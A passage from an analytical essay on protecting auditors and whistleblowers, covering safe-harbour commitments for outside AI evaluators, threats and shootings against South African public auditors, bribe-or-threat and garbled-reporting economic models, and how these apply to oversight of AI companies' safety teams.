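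Both conditions are sensible for auditors with deep access to a developer's systems, but they could exclude people if applied to everyone. Professional best practices tend to be designed for organisations with secure computers and written procedures, while the artist who tested Midjourney had just a paid account. Safe harbour conditions could reasonably be stricter for people with more access.

The widest commitment so far is in a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025, which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give independent outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, whether by legal action or by technical means, which would include closing an account. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse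 private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow a disclosure procedure that normally lets the company delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Each company still chooses which evaluators to admit, using criteria it publishes, so the code may not help researchers who are turned away.

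American lawmakers have done less. California's SB 53 protects developers' employees but not outside testers. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 so that they could study bias and other faults in generative AI. The Office refused in October 2024 because it found that their difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as the companies' terms of service, which it cannot change. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But it defines that research as work on security flaws, so a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not qualify.

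### What a voluntary promise cannot bind

A developer's promise covers only what the developer itself might do, and even a generous one leaves several kinds of pressure untouched:

| Threat to an outside researcher | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour | Law against abusive suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sues over the testing | Protects | No effect | Protects in some courts |
| Developer closes the account | No effect | Protects | No effect |
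| Another company sues | Developer vouches for the researcher | No effect | Protects in some courts |
| Subpoena in an unrelated case | Probably no effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Criminal charges | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Visa ban | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Criminal law is the most serious gap. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so a researcher who checks whether a model will produce them could face prosecution even if the developer invited the test. Longpre and colleagues think only a statute could guarantee protection. A policy of not prosecuting such researchers is easier to adopt, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or other countries.

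A developer can also withdraw its published promise. A researcher who relied on it would have a good argument in court if the company sued over tests done while the promise was in force. Later tests would not be covered, though, so a researcher halfway through a two-year study would have to stop or carry on without protection. A fixed-term contract or a law would prevent this, but most outside researchers don't have a contract.

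## Threats and violence against public auditors in South Africa

The Auditor-General of South Africa heads a public office that checks the accounts of government bodies, including the country's 257 municipalities. Its auditors visit council offices, ask for contracts and invoices, and report money that officials misspent or cannot account for. Only 33 municipalities got a clean audit for the 2016–17 financial year. A bad result can cost managers their bonuses and draw attention to corrupt contracts.

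A South African municipality can't refuse an audit by the Auditor-General, whereas an AI developer can decline to invite an evaluator back. People who want a better audit result than they deserve therefore have to influence the auditors directly. Some have offered auditors bribes, and others have threatened to kill them.

### Death threats, a hostage-taking and a shooting

In December 2017 a committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2017) condemned threats against staff of the Auditor-General's office during that year's municipal audits. The following May, the office pulled its team out of eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban, because the team was no longer safe, according to BusinessLIVE's *Auditor-General employee gets death threat working in Durban municipality* (2018). In City Press's *Death threats force state auditors out of Durban*, a city executive said the threats,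 which involved anonymous callers, came after auditors requested documents from the city's investigations unit and purchasing department. The people behind the threats told the auditors to stop asking. They evidently knew what the auditors had requested, which suggests that someone inside the city helped them.

BusinessLIVE's *Auditor-general Kimi Makwetu's personnel terrorised at municipalities* (2018) describes several more incidents that the Auditor-General, Kimi Makwetu, wrote to Parliament about that October. In Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, two auditors and a city official were checking the city's assets when subcontractors took them hostage for about four hours. In Moretele, an official told the audit team that his cousin had lost his job over their findings and wanted to kill the auditor concerned. In Emfuleni, south of Johannesburg, an intruder shot and wounded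 an auditor at a guesthouse.

The South African government confirmed the Emfuleni shooting in *Minister Zweli Mkhize condemns attack on Auditor-General of South Africa staff*. But Makwetu wrote that nobody yet knew whether it was related to the audit. The attacker took two laptops and a phone, so it could have been an ordinary robbery or an attempt to steal the audit files. The office withdrew the team without waiting to find out.

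In December 2019 Makwetu gave Parliament a list of eight further incidents. Only two of those listed in BusinessLIVE's *State auditors facing more intimidation and bribery, Kimi Makwetu says* (2019) clearly raised the prospect of physical harm, although DispatchLIVE's *'You're costing us our bonuses'* (2019) presents the incidents as threats to auditors' lives. The municipal manager of Victor Khanye, east of Johannesburg, allegedly told auditors that someone might kidnap them over their work on public contracts, which the manager denied, according to Fin24 (2019). In Nelson Mandela Bay, someone left newspaper articles in the auditors' office about killings connected with the matters they were auditing, and the team had to leave. The other six included an alleged bribe offer from a chief financial officer, xenophobic remarks, and a complaint from employees of a state water company that the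 audit was costing them their bonuses.

The office's national figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The Auditor-General of South Africa's 2019 *Presentation by Auditor General on Local Government Audit outcomes* has a single row for "contestations, pushbacks, threats and intimidation", which groups good-faith disputes over accounting rules with death threats. It marks an increase in eight of the nine provinces. Some incidents never reach the office's lists. One auditor told Daily Maverick that managers in Mossel Bay had made racist comments about his competence in 2018, and that the audit had left him too exhausted to take the matter further.

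The most detailed public lists date from 2018 and 2019. They show that the threats were real and widespread, but they are too uneven to serve as a baseline for judging whether threats have become more common since.

### New powers for the Auditor-General

Until 2019, the office could recommend that a municipality recover lost money, but it could do little if the municipal manager ignored the recommendation. The Public Audit Amendment Act, which took effect on 1 April that year, gave the office power to act when its recommendations were ignored. The Act applies to material irregularities, meaning fraud, theft, lawbreaking or a breach of duty that causes, or is likely to cause, serious loss or harm.

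The amended *Public Audit Act, 2004 (Act No. 25 of 2004)* (acts.co.za, 2004) lets the Auditor-General refer a suspected irregularity to another public body for investigation, and that body must report back the outcome. The Auditor-General can also set a deadline in the audit report for fixing the problem. If the responsible official misses it, the Auditor-General must take remedial action, which the official has to carry out. An official who still fails to act can receive a certificate of debt, an order to personally repay the state's loss.

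In the first section's model, a power like this gives auditors more reason to speak, because a report is more likely to change something, but it also gives a municipal manager more reason to stop the report. A committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2018) seems to have foreseen this danger. Before the law took effect, it wrote that the new powers would work only with proactive security planning for audit teams. The threats on Makwetu's December 2019 list came after the change, but there had been so many before it that we can't tell from the list whether the Act made things worse.

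### The shootings in Ekurhuleni

The worst violence came later, against auditors who worked for a city. Mpho Mafole was head of forensic audits in Ekurhuleni, the municipality east of Johannesburg, and had been an investigations manager at the Auditor-General's office, according to Jacaranda FM's *Ekurhuleni head of forensic audits gunned down* (2025). He was shot dead on 30 June 2025 while driving home from work.

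Mafole was auditing contracts for chemical toilets and for the sale of electricity and water, together worth about R4 billion (some $225 million). Goodall (2025) reports in *Three Ekurhuleni auditors shot, two killed, probing the same R4bn contracts* that, according to the news site News24, attackers had shot two other city auditors working on those contracts, killing one. A News24 journalist said that nothing was known beyond this overlap. Police arrested a 40-year-old man about three weeks after Mafole's death (Ramushwana, 2025, *Man arrested in connection with Mpho Mafole's murder due in court*). Three shootings among the few people auditing the same contracts are unlikely to be a coincidence, even in an area with a lot of violent crime, but the overlap doesn't show who ordered them, if anyone did.

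### Why a threat makes a bribe cheaper

Colombian drug cartels used to offer judges and officials a choice of *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this offer. The model applies to any official who can grant a favour, so in the discussion below the official is an auditor and the favour is a clean report.

A group that wants the report can offer a bribe *b*, threaten harm *h*, or do both. The auditor earns a salary *w*. Going along with the group costs the auditor *k*, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. (The paper has *c* for *k* and *p* for *h*.) An auditor who goes along ends up with *w* + *b* − *k*, and one who refuses ends up with *w* − *h*. The auditor therefore goes along if

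*b* ≥ *k* − *h*

Each dollar of threatened harm reduces the bribe the group has to pay by a dollar. The auditor's salary doesn't affect the size of the bribe, because in this simple version the auditor keeps the salary either way.

Threats also take few resources, because the group only has to carry them out against people who refuse. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC told 463 mayors to resign or face kidnapping or death. Within two months 222 had resigned, and two mayors were dead. Some officials can't comply even if they want to, perhaps because a superior is watching, and others never would. Let *a* be the probability that the auditor is able to accept the bribe. The group then pays it with probability *a* and has to inflict the harm with probability 1 − *a*.

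Suppose an auditor earns $100,000, complying with the group would cost the auditor $40,000, and *a* is 80 percent. If the group can only bribe, it must offer the full $40,000. It pays only if it gets the report, so the bribe is worthwhile if the report is worth at least $40,000 to the group.

Suppose the group can also make threats. Harming an auditor is expensive because attackers charge for their work and may get caught, and severe harm is more expensive than mild harm. Assume that inflicting harm the auditor would count as a loss of *h* thousand dollars costs the group *h*²/10 thousand dollars. Raising the threat by $1,000 lets the group cut the bribe by $1,000, which saves it $800 on average. It also adds about *h*/5 thousand dollars to the cost of the attack, which the group has to pay one time in five. The saving equals the expected extra cost when *h* is 20, so the group threatens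 $20,000 of harm and offers a bribe of $20,000.

On average the group now spends $16,000 on bribes (80 percent of $20,000) and $8,000 on attacks (20 percent of $40,000), or $24,000 in total. It gets the report 80 percent of the time, so the attempt pays off if the report is worth $30,000 or more. A contractor with $35,000 at stake would have left the auditor alone when only bribes were possible, but now has a reason to try.

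An auditor who refuses ends up with $80,000, which is the salary minus the harm. An auditor who goes along also ends up with $80,000, which is the salary plus a $20,000 bribe, minus $40,000 for conscience and risk. Someone who could earn $90,000 elsewhere would have taken the job at a safe office, but won't take this one. So in the model, threats lead to both more corruption and weaker auditors. Nthabiseng Khunou, the chair of South Africa's parliamentary committee, also warned in 2018 that threats would make it harder to recruit capable people. This was a forecast, and the committee gave no figures on recruitment.

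Losing capable officials can also lead to further losses. Dal Bó and colleagues show that if weaker officials enforce the law less well, threats become easier to make, which drives away the next group of capable candidates. A temporary crackdown might then have a lasting effect, because it could attract people who can keep order afterwards.

The model is harsher than the South African record in one way. It assumes that everyone who is able to accept does so, whereas the public knows about most of the South African incidents because auditors refused and reported them. The record also has no clear case of one person both offering an auditor a bribe and threatening them. Makwetu's 2019 list includes bribe offers and threats, but in different municipalities.

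### What each defence changes

The table recalculates the same example under several changes. The "smallest favour worth seeking" is the least a clean report must be worth before the group will try to get one.

| | Threatened harm | Bribe | Smallest favour worth seeking | What the job is worth to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | None | $40,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Bribes and threats | $20,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
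| Inflicting harm costs twice as much | $10,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| Each $1 of bribe costs the group $1.50 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $37,500 | $70,000 |
| Chance that the auditor can accept falls to 50 percent | $5,000 | $35,000 | $37,500 | $95,000 |

Police protection raises the cost of attacking auditors. The Auditor-General's office contacts the police before an audit starts, and after the hostage-taking in Tshwane, city police accompanied the auditors for the rest of their asset checks. If protection doubles the cost of an attack, the group in the example halves its threat. But an escort at the council offices would not have helped the auditor in the Emfuleni guesthouse or Mafole on his drive home. Attackers can wait until an auditor is least protected, so partial protection may raise their costs by much less than the police spend on it.

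Moving a team also makes its members harder to reach. Under the office's procedure, staff say when they feel unsafe, managers withdraw them, and nobody goes back until law enforcement has assessed the risk. But a withdrawal can give the people making threats part of what they want. Those who threatened the Durban auditors wanted the document requests to stop, and the withdrawal interrupted the work. If any threat reliably delays an audit by a few months, people will make threats just for the delay. The office reduces this incentive by working from its own premises when it can't be sure a site is safe, though its auditors still depend on the municipality to send the documents. By November 2018 the parliamentary committee was reporting restored relations with eThekwini and two other municipalities.

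Rotating auditors between municipalities works mainly by making a clean report worth less to a corrupt manager, since a new team might reopen the file next year. If rotation halves the report's value from $50,000 to $25,000, that value falls below the $30,000 at which the group would act. But new auditors need time to learn where a municipality hides its problems.

Makwetu wanted Parliament to summon three of the accused officials from different provinces and question them on camera. Publicity of this kind makes an attack riskier for the attacker, because the person who made the threat becomes an obvious suspect. It can also make a clean report less valuable, since readers who know about the threat will trust it less. Publicity should be used carefully, because an accusation can be wrong, as the manager in Victor Khanye says it was, and frequent stories about death threats could discourage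 the people the office wants to hire.

Criminal penalties can target threats or bribes. South African law makes it an offence to hinder or interfere with the Auditor-General's staff. A penalty for violence deters attacks only in proportion to the chance of a conviction. If a contractor hires a gunman and the police catch only the gunman, the contractor may have to pay more for the next attack but goes unpunished for the first.

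Stricter controls on bribery deter groups with little at stake, but a group with a lot at stake will replace some of the bribe with a larger threat. In the table, the harm rises from $20,000 to $30,000, which leaves the auditor worse off. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found something similar among local politicians in Italy. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and criminals attacked them more often. Higher pay probably made them less willing to risk their jobs for a bribe, which left violence as the main way to influence them. A government that cracks down on the bribery of auditors should therefore strengthen their protection at the same time.

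Keeping copies of the evidence elsewhere lowers the chance that the auditor can give the group what it wants. An intruder who steals a laptop gains little if the files are also on a server in another city. If a colleague has the same files and will publish anyway, the frightened auditor cannot give the group a clean report. In the example, cutting that chance from 80 to 50 percent reduces the threatened harm by three-quarters, because the group would have to carry out many more of its threats. This only works if the group knows about the copies beforehand. Otherwise it may punish an auditor for refusing a request the auditor could not have met.

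Copies also don't prevent revenge. Attacking an auditor who has already refused gains the group nothing in that case, but a group that deals with many auditors may do it to keep its threats believable. In Ekurhuleni, at least three people were auditing the same contracts, and if the shootings were connected, having colleagues who could carry on didn't protect any of them.

### Legal immunity and physical danger

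Dal Bó and colleagues also count lawsuits and smear campaigns as "lead", and extend the model to ask when officials should have immunity from prosecution. Immunity protects honest officials from false charges, but it also protects corrupt officials from true ones. Where courts often act on false charges, protecting honest officials matters more, and immunity reduces corruption. Where courts are good at telling true charges from false ones, immunity increases corruption. In 2002 the head of Argentina's central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity for the bank's leaders, partly because the risk of lawsuits from the banks they regulated made it hard to recruit good directors. Congress refused, and Blejer resigned.

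Immunity from lawsuits does not reduce the risk of violence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are using nuclear material for weapons, have legal immunity for their official work. Some of them were in Iran in June 2025 when Israel, and then the United States, bombed nuclear sites there. The Iranian newspaper *Kayhan* called for the execution of the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, while Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that inspectors faced any threat. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency withdrew its inspectors in early July, although their immunity was still valid. The withdrawal left the agency unable to check what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

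### Violence in disputes over AI

There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone attacking or physically threatening an AI evaluator to change a finding. That may mean it hasn't happened, or that the people involved kept quiet, as auditors sometimes do.

People have also threatened the staff of AI companies, but for a different reason. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report that a man allegedly threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. San Francisco police also responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. These threats came amid growing public opposition to AI, and none appears to have been intended to suppress a safety report. Similar threats could still reach overseers, because safety teams work for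 the same companies and an attacker angry at a company is unlikely to distinguish them from other employees.

AI evaluators probably face less physical danger than South African auditors. They work mostly on computers, often far from the developer's premises, while municipal auditors spend weeks in the towns whose officials they are investigating. A large developer would also risk far more by ordering an attack than it could gain from a better evaluation, and it has less risky ways to apply pressure. The danger would be higher for public inspectors who had to visit data centres in a hostile country.

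The bribe-or-threat model applies to AI auditing more readily than the violence does, because the threatened harm can be anything the auditor wants to avoid. A developer could offer an evaluator a place in the next round of testing and imply that a harsh report would end the evaluator's access. Doing so would take very little money or effort and break no obvious law. If the model is right, pressure this easy to apply should be common wherever a favourable report is valuable, though no one has measured how common it is. The effect on recruitment could also be stronger than in South Africa, since many good evaluators could earn much more by working for a developer.

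Keeping copies of the evidence is harder in AI audits. South Africa's Auditor-General can store a municipality's invoices on the office's own servers. An AI evaluator may have a method for making a pathogen, or records that belong to the developer under the contract, and each extra copy could be stolen. A developer could agree to lodge an encrypted copy with a regulator, which would open it only if the evaluator reported pressure. Neither the developer nor anyone who threatened the evaluator could then destroy the evidence.

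## Reports that cannot be traced to the person who made them

The people who threatened South Africa's auditors knew whom to threaten, because the auditors came to their offices. A manager at an AI company who has hidden a failed safety test often doesn't know which employee might report it. A regulator or board can help protect that employee by never revealing who sent the report, but the manager may still work out who it was from what happens next, such as the arrival of an inspector.

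Garbling means adding deliberate randomness to reports, or to the response to them, so that no one can infer who complained. For example, a regulator might inspect some teams that nobody has complained about.

### How an inspection reveals a complaint

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, modelled this problem with three parties. The principal, such as a regulator, wants to stop misbehaviour but can't observe it. The agent, such as a manager, may misbehave. The monitor, such as an employee, sees what the agent does and can send the principal a private message. The principal can then intervene, for instance by sending inspectors. The agent never sees the message, only whether an intervention happens. (The model later appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019).)

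The principal moves first and commits to two probabilities: *i1*, the chance of an intervention after a complaint, and *i0*, the chance of one when nobody has complained. The agent then decides whether to misbehave and tells the monitor what punishment will follow an intervention. The monitor moves last and either complains or stays silent.

Suppose the regulator inspects only after complaints, so *i0* is zero. The manager tells the employee, "If an inspector ever comes here, you're finished." The employee stays silent, no inspector comes, and the manager never has to punish anyone. The threat works even though the regulator would have kept the employee's message secret. The regulator receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

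If a regulator also inspects teams that nobody has complained about, a manager can be less certain that an inspection means an employee complained. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the employee has complained, and that the regulator inspects after 80 percent of complaints. If it inspects only 2 percent of the teams that nobody complains about, an inspection raises the manager's estimate to 94 percent. If it inspects 40 percent of them, the estimate rises only to 46 percent.

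A manager who threatens to punish the employee after any inspection now sometimes has to carry out the threat even when the employee kept quiet. The method works mainly because doing so also hurts the manager.

### What silence costs the manager

Let *v* be the value the monitor puts on an intervention after reporting truthfully, and suppose that an intervention is worth nothing to a monitor who stayed silent. Let *r* be the harm the agent threatens to inflict if an intervention occurs. A monitor who reports can expect *i1* × (*v* − *r*). A monitor who stays silent can expect −*i0* × *r*, because an intervention may happen anyway and bring the punishment with it. The monitor therefore reports if

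*i1* × (*v* − *r*) ≥ −*i0* × *r*

which is the same as

*r* ≤ *i1* × *v* / (*i1* − *i0*)

The agent has to threaten more than the amount on the right to silence the monitor. Once the monitor is silent, interventions happen with probability *i0*, so the agent's expected cost is *i0* times the cost of the retaliation.

Suppose *v* is 10 and retaliation hurts the agent as much as it hurts the monitor. If *i1* is 0.8 and *i0* is 0.02, the threat must exceed 8/0.78, or about 10.3, and the agent's expected loss from silencing the monitor is only about 0.2. If *i0* is 0.4 instead, the threat must exceed 20 and the expected loss is 8.

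Whether the manager will accept that large a loss depends on the stakes. Suppose the manager gains 10 from misbehaving and loses 15 if inspectors come and find out. If the employee speaks, the manager loses 12 on average (80 percent of 15), whatever *i0* is. The table compares this with the manager's average loss from keeping the employee silent, which allows for the chance that inspectors come anyway.

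| Chance of inspection without a complaint | Threat needed | Expected cost of retaliation | Manager's total expected loss if employee is silent | Manager's total expected loss if employee speaks | Does the manager misbehave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 percent | 10.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12 | Yes |
| 20 percent | 13.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 12 | Yes |
| 40 percent | 20 | 8 | 14 | 12 | No |

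At 40 percent, the manager would rather let the employee report misbehaviour than pay for silence. But either way, misbehaviour would cost the manager at least 12 and bring in only 10, so the manager behaves and the employee has nothing to report.

In this version of the model, the cheapest policy that stops misbehaviour leaves some complaints uninvestigated. With the numbers above, the regulator would investigate two-thirds of complaints and inspect 30 percent of the teams without one. If it investigated every complaint, it would have to inspect 33 percent of those teams to get the same result. The saving is small here, and a regulator that ignored a third of its warnings would have trouble defending itself after a disaster. Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that, for this reason, a government may prefer to investigate every complaint.

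### Getting complaints first

A real regulator doesn't know *v* or what a manager stands to gain, so it can't calculate the right probabilities. It can't learn much from the number of complaints either. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that under any single policy, any number of complaints is compatible with any amount of misbehaviour. Employees may stay silent because they are frightened or because their managers are honest, and they may file many complaints because they hold grudges.

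Their rule for a regulator in this position is to get monitors to complain first, then scale up enforcement while keeping the ratio of *i1* to *i0* constant. The threat needed to silence someone depends only on that ratio. In the example, the threat needed is 20 whether the probabilities are 80 and 40 percent or 10 and 5 percent. A regulator can therefore start with few inspections and raise *i0* relative to *i1* until complaints arrive.

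Scaling up this way also makes the complaints informative. Suppose employees complain at 30 percent of sites under the low rates and at 10 percent after the regulator has multiplied both rates by eight. Employees are as free to speak as before, so the fall must come from managers changing their behavior, and at least 20 percent of sites must have stopped misbehaving. This holds even if some complaints are malicious, but only once managers have had time to react to the new policy. Until then, the number of complaints should not change.

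Increasing only *i1*, the share of complaints investigated, can make complaints easier to suppress. If a regulator that investigates 40 percent of complaints and 20 percent of everyone else promises to investigate 80 percent of complaints, the threat needed to silence an employee falls from 20 to 13.3.

Some evidence suggests that people complain more when a regulator also inspects without waiting for complaints. Until 2004, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only when someone complained. The person best placed to complain was often the company's own auditor, who risked losing the client. The panel then began checking between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this evidence only suggestive, partly because accounting standards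 were changing across Europe at the same time. The case is still relevant to AI because hired evaluators are in a similar position to those auditors.

Brazil offers stronger evidence, because its government chose municipalities to audit by lottery. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, found that as soon as the government announced an audit, the chance of a complaint from that municipality rose to three or four times its earlier level. The increase was larger where auditors went on to find more corruption. At the time, Brazil had no specific law to protect whistleblowers. The lottery may have protected people who complained, since nobody could blame them for an audit drawn at random. But people may also have complained because they expected the auditors to listen. Either effect would help a regulator that wants more reports.

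### An experiment in two garment factories

The regulator can also add the randomness when it records a complaint, before deciding what to do about it. The best field test of this comes from Bangladesh, where factory workers have good reason to keep quiet about their supervisors. In an earlier survey of garment workers there, 20 percent said they had seen physical harassment at work, but only 1 percent said it had happened to them.

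Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 workers from two plants of a large clothing manufacturer by phone. They asked each worker whether a line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The company's senior managers wanted the information and knew they would receive only combined results.

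The researchers randomly varied three features of the interview. Some workers answered directly, while for others the system recorded every "yes" correctly but changed 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes", a method the researchers call hard garbling. The interviewer explained this beforehand. If the records leaked, a supervisor who found a "yes" next to a worker's name couldn't tell whether the worker had complained. Some interviewers also spent time building rapport by chatting about family and hobbies. For some workers, the interviewers left out questions about their production team and supervisor.

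Under direct questioning, with no extra rapport and with team details recorded, 1.5 percent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 percent sexual harassment and 9.9 percent threats. Hard garbling raised the rate for physical harassment by 290 percent, to about 5.9 percent, for sexual harassment by 271 percent, to about 6.6 percent, and for threats by 45 percent, to about 14.4 percent. The rates under hard garbling are estimates of the share of workers who themselves answered "yes", after removing the answers that the system had switched.

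Building rapport had no clear effect overall. It may have encouraged women and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, but the differences could be due to chance. Not asking workers about their team and supervisor also had no clear effect, and it prevented the company from learning how many supervisors were responsible. Workers may not have felt anonymous even without those questions, since the interviewers had called them on numbers supplied by the company's personnel department.

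An older technique, randomised response, leaves the switching to the person who answers. A worker might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one or a two, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no". If enough workers do so, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory this technique is no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation. The paper's laboratory experiments confirmed that hard garbling does better than direct questions. Hard garbling still protects a worker when everyone else is too afraid to speak, because the system keeps producing "yes" answers.

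### Working back to the true rate

Switching answers hides individuals but not the overall rate. Let *p* now be the share of people who really answer "yes", *g* the share of "no" answers that the system switches, and *y* the share of "yes" answers in the records. The records contain all the real complaints plus the switched answers, so

*y* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *g*

and therefore

*p* = (*y* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

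If *p* is 6 percent and *g* is 20 percent, *y* is 24.8 percent. Someone who knows only *y* and *g* can subtract 0.2 from 0.248, divide by 0.8, and recover the 6 percent. But only about 24 percent of the recorded complaints (6 of every 24.8) are real, so anyone with a complaint recorded under their name can plausibly say that the computer generated it.

For the same reason, it would be unfair to fire a manager over one recorded complaint. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training the supervisor or making the annual review more thorough. These also give a malicious worker less to gain from a false accusation.

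The estimate becomes more precise if the system records a "yes" for a fixed number of people instead of tossing a separate coin for each. Suppose 6 percent of 500 surveyed employees have a real complaint. With separate coin tosses, the estimate would usually fall within about 4 percentage points of the truth. If the system chooses exactly 100 employees in advance and records a "yes" for them whatever they answer, the margin shrinks to about 1 point. The researchers used a version of this in Bangladesh, choosing 2 of every 10 answers. Fixing the number protects people slightly less if the records leak, because anyone who knows how many answers were forced can work out how many of the other "yes" answers are real.

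The researchers also estimated that when at least one worker on a team reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8 percent chance that a second worker on the team did too. They conclude that victims are often isolated, which would weaken any system that holds a complaint until another one matches it. The estimate may overstate their isolation, because it used about seven interviews per team and teams averaged 53 members. If 7.7 percent of workers were victims, as the garbled answers suggest, a team of 53 would have about four.

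### Doubts about the experiment

Besides describing the switching to workers in the hard garbling group, the interviewer told them that "our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue". Some may have trusted that assurance without caring about the rest. Two checks count against this explanation. Over 90 percent of the workers correctly answered two questions about how the system worked. The interviewers then asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and the hard garbling group was no more likely to complain. If the assurance had made workers more trusting in general, they should have been more open about that too.

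The results are also less precise than the large percentages suggest, because so few workers reported physical or sexual harassment under direct questioning. The 2023 paper departed from the statistical method the researchers had registered in advance, which made its results look stronger. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) used the planned method in slides also titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. All three increases were still statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but no longer at 1 percent.

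A larger trial should settle some of this. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) planned to survey 5,377 workers and give every group assurances as similar as possible. The plan compares direct questions with garbled surveys, which switch 1 percent or 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes". If more protection makes workers more willing to report, the 20 percent version should bring more complaints. To see whether garbling produces false complaints, the researchers also planned to ask about fatal accidents at the factories, which they can check against newspaper reports. They report that two smaller surveys had already replicated the main effect. The trial's registry entry (Boudreau, 2026) listed the survey as unfinished on 4 January.

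The bigger gap is that nobody lost anything in the first experiment. Management received only totals, so no supervisor had a particular reason to find out who had talked. Getting people to complain is the first half of the rule, and the researchers did that. They did not test what happens when enforcement follows, when supervisors might threaten worse punishments and workers might start accusing supervisors they dislike.

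### A small AI safety team

A whistleblower's identity is much harder to protect on a small safety team at an AI company than in a factory with thousands of workers. On a team of ten, for example, only three people might know that a manager left several failed test runs out of the data the company gave an outside evaluator.

A garbled survey of the team would reveal very little. Suppose one person complains and the system has a 20 percent chance of changing each "no" to "yes". The records would then show three or more complaints 56 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent if nobody had complained. If the system instead chose exactly two answers in advance to record as "yes", a third "yes" would prove to the regulator that someone had complained. But a manager who saw the total would also know this, and would have only three names to consider.

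Random inspections don't depend on team size, but they help less when few people know the facts. A manager who can't tell which of the three spoke may punish all of them, perhaps by dissolving the team. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention similar group punishments in other settings, such as officials cutting off a whole community from public services after complaints. Punishing three people does more damage to the company than punishing one, especially when skilled researchers are hard to replace. But a reorganisation looks less like retaliation than a dismissal.

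Technical detail is a more serious problem. A computer can generate a false "yes", but not a believable false report that someone removed the failed runs from a particular biology test in March. If an inspector arrives and asks for those runs, the manager can guess who sent the report, even if there were many random inspections that year. To avoid this, inspectors need to ask for the same records every time, such as the complete logs of every test from a given quarter. A complaint can then affect which team they visit, but not which records they request. The drawback is that they would collect far more data than they need, and someone would have to search it.

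Retaliation may also hurt an AI manager much less than it hurts the employee, though the worked example assumed equal harm. A dismissal that loses an employee $300,000 may only slightly inconvenience the manager who arranged it. If retaliation does the manager a tenth of the harm it does the employee, the manager loses 0.8 instead of 8 by silencing the employee in the table's last row. The manager would then misbehave and accept that loss to keep the employee silent. The employee would speak only if the regulator inspected teams without complaints at least 77 percent as often as teams with them. Laws that increase the manager's loss from retaliating therefore reduce the number of random inspections a regulator needs. Garbling can't replace those laws, but each makes the other more effective.

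Random inspections also burden people who have done nothing wrong. An inspection might occupy a safety team for a week just before a release. In the table, an honest manager loses nothing from an inspection. If the loss were more than 5, the 40 percent policy would stop working. An honest manager would lose more than 2 on average, while a dishonest one would gain 10 and lose 12, for a net loss of 2, so misbehaving would be the better choice. These inspections need to be frequent but demand little of honest people, which is another reason to collect standard records automatically.

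### What a company or regulator could do

A regulator with only a few frontier developers to oversee could randomly select safety tests instead of companies. For example, it might examine every test that someone complains about and a random 20 percent of the others. With *v* at 10, an employee would then stay silent only under a threat of more than 12.5, and a manager would have to carry out that threat one time in five. This gives much less protection than the 40 percent policy, but it ensures that every serious warning is investigated. The regulator should announce the percentage but not the exact number of random checks. A developer that expected exactly 20 checks and received 23 would know there had been three complaints.

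Inspectors would also have to keep making random visits in years when they found nothing, which is when a legislature is most likely to cut their budget. If the random visits stopped, a company would know that any visit followed a complaint.

The same reasoning supports giving outside assessors continuous access. An assessor who reads internal records every day can open a particular file without a tip, so opening it doesn't suggest that anyone talked. The employee-like access that Altman promised would have protected OpenAI's staff in this way, but the company's later terms give its assessors much less access.

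Companies could use hard garbling in surveys of all their staff. A survey might ask whether a manager has pressed the employee to soften or leave out a safety result in the past three months. With 500 answers, the board would learn whether this was rare or routine and could compare results from year to year, but it could not learn which test was affected. An outside organisation should run the survey, because employees have to believe that the switching happens and that nobody keeps the original answers. Software could switch answers before anyone saw them, whereas in Bangladesh the interviewer heard each worker's real answer over the phone.

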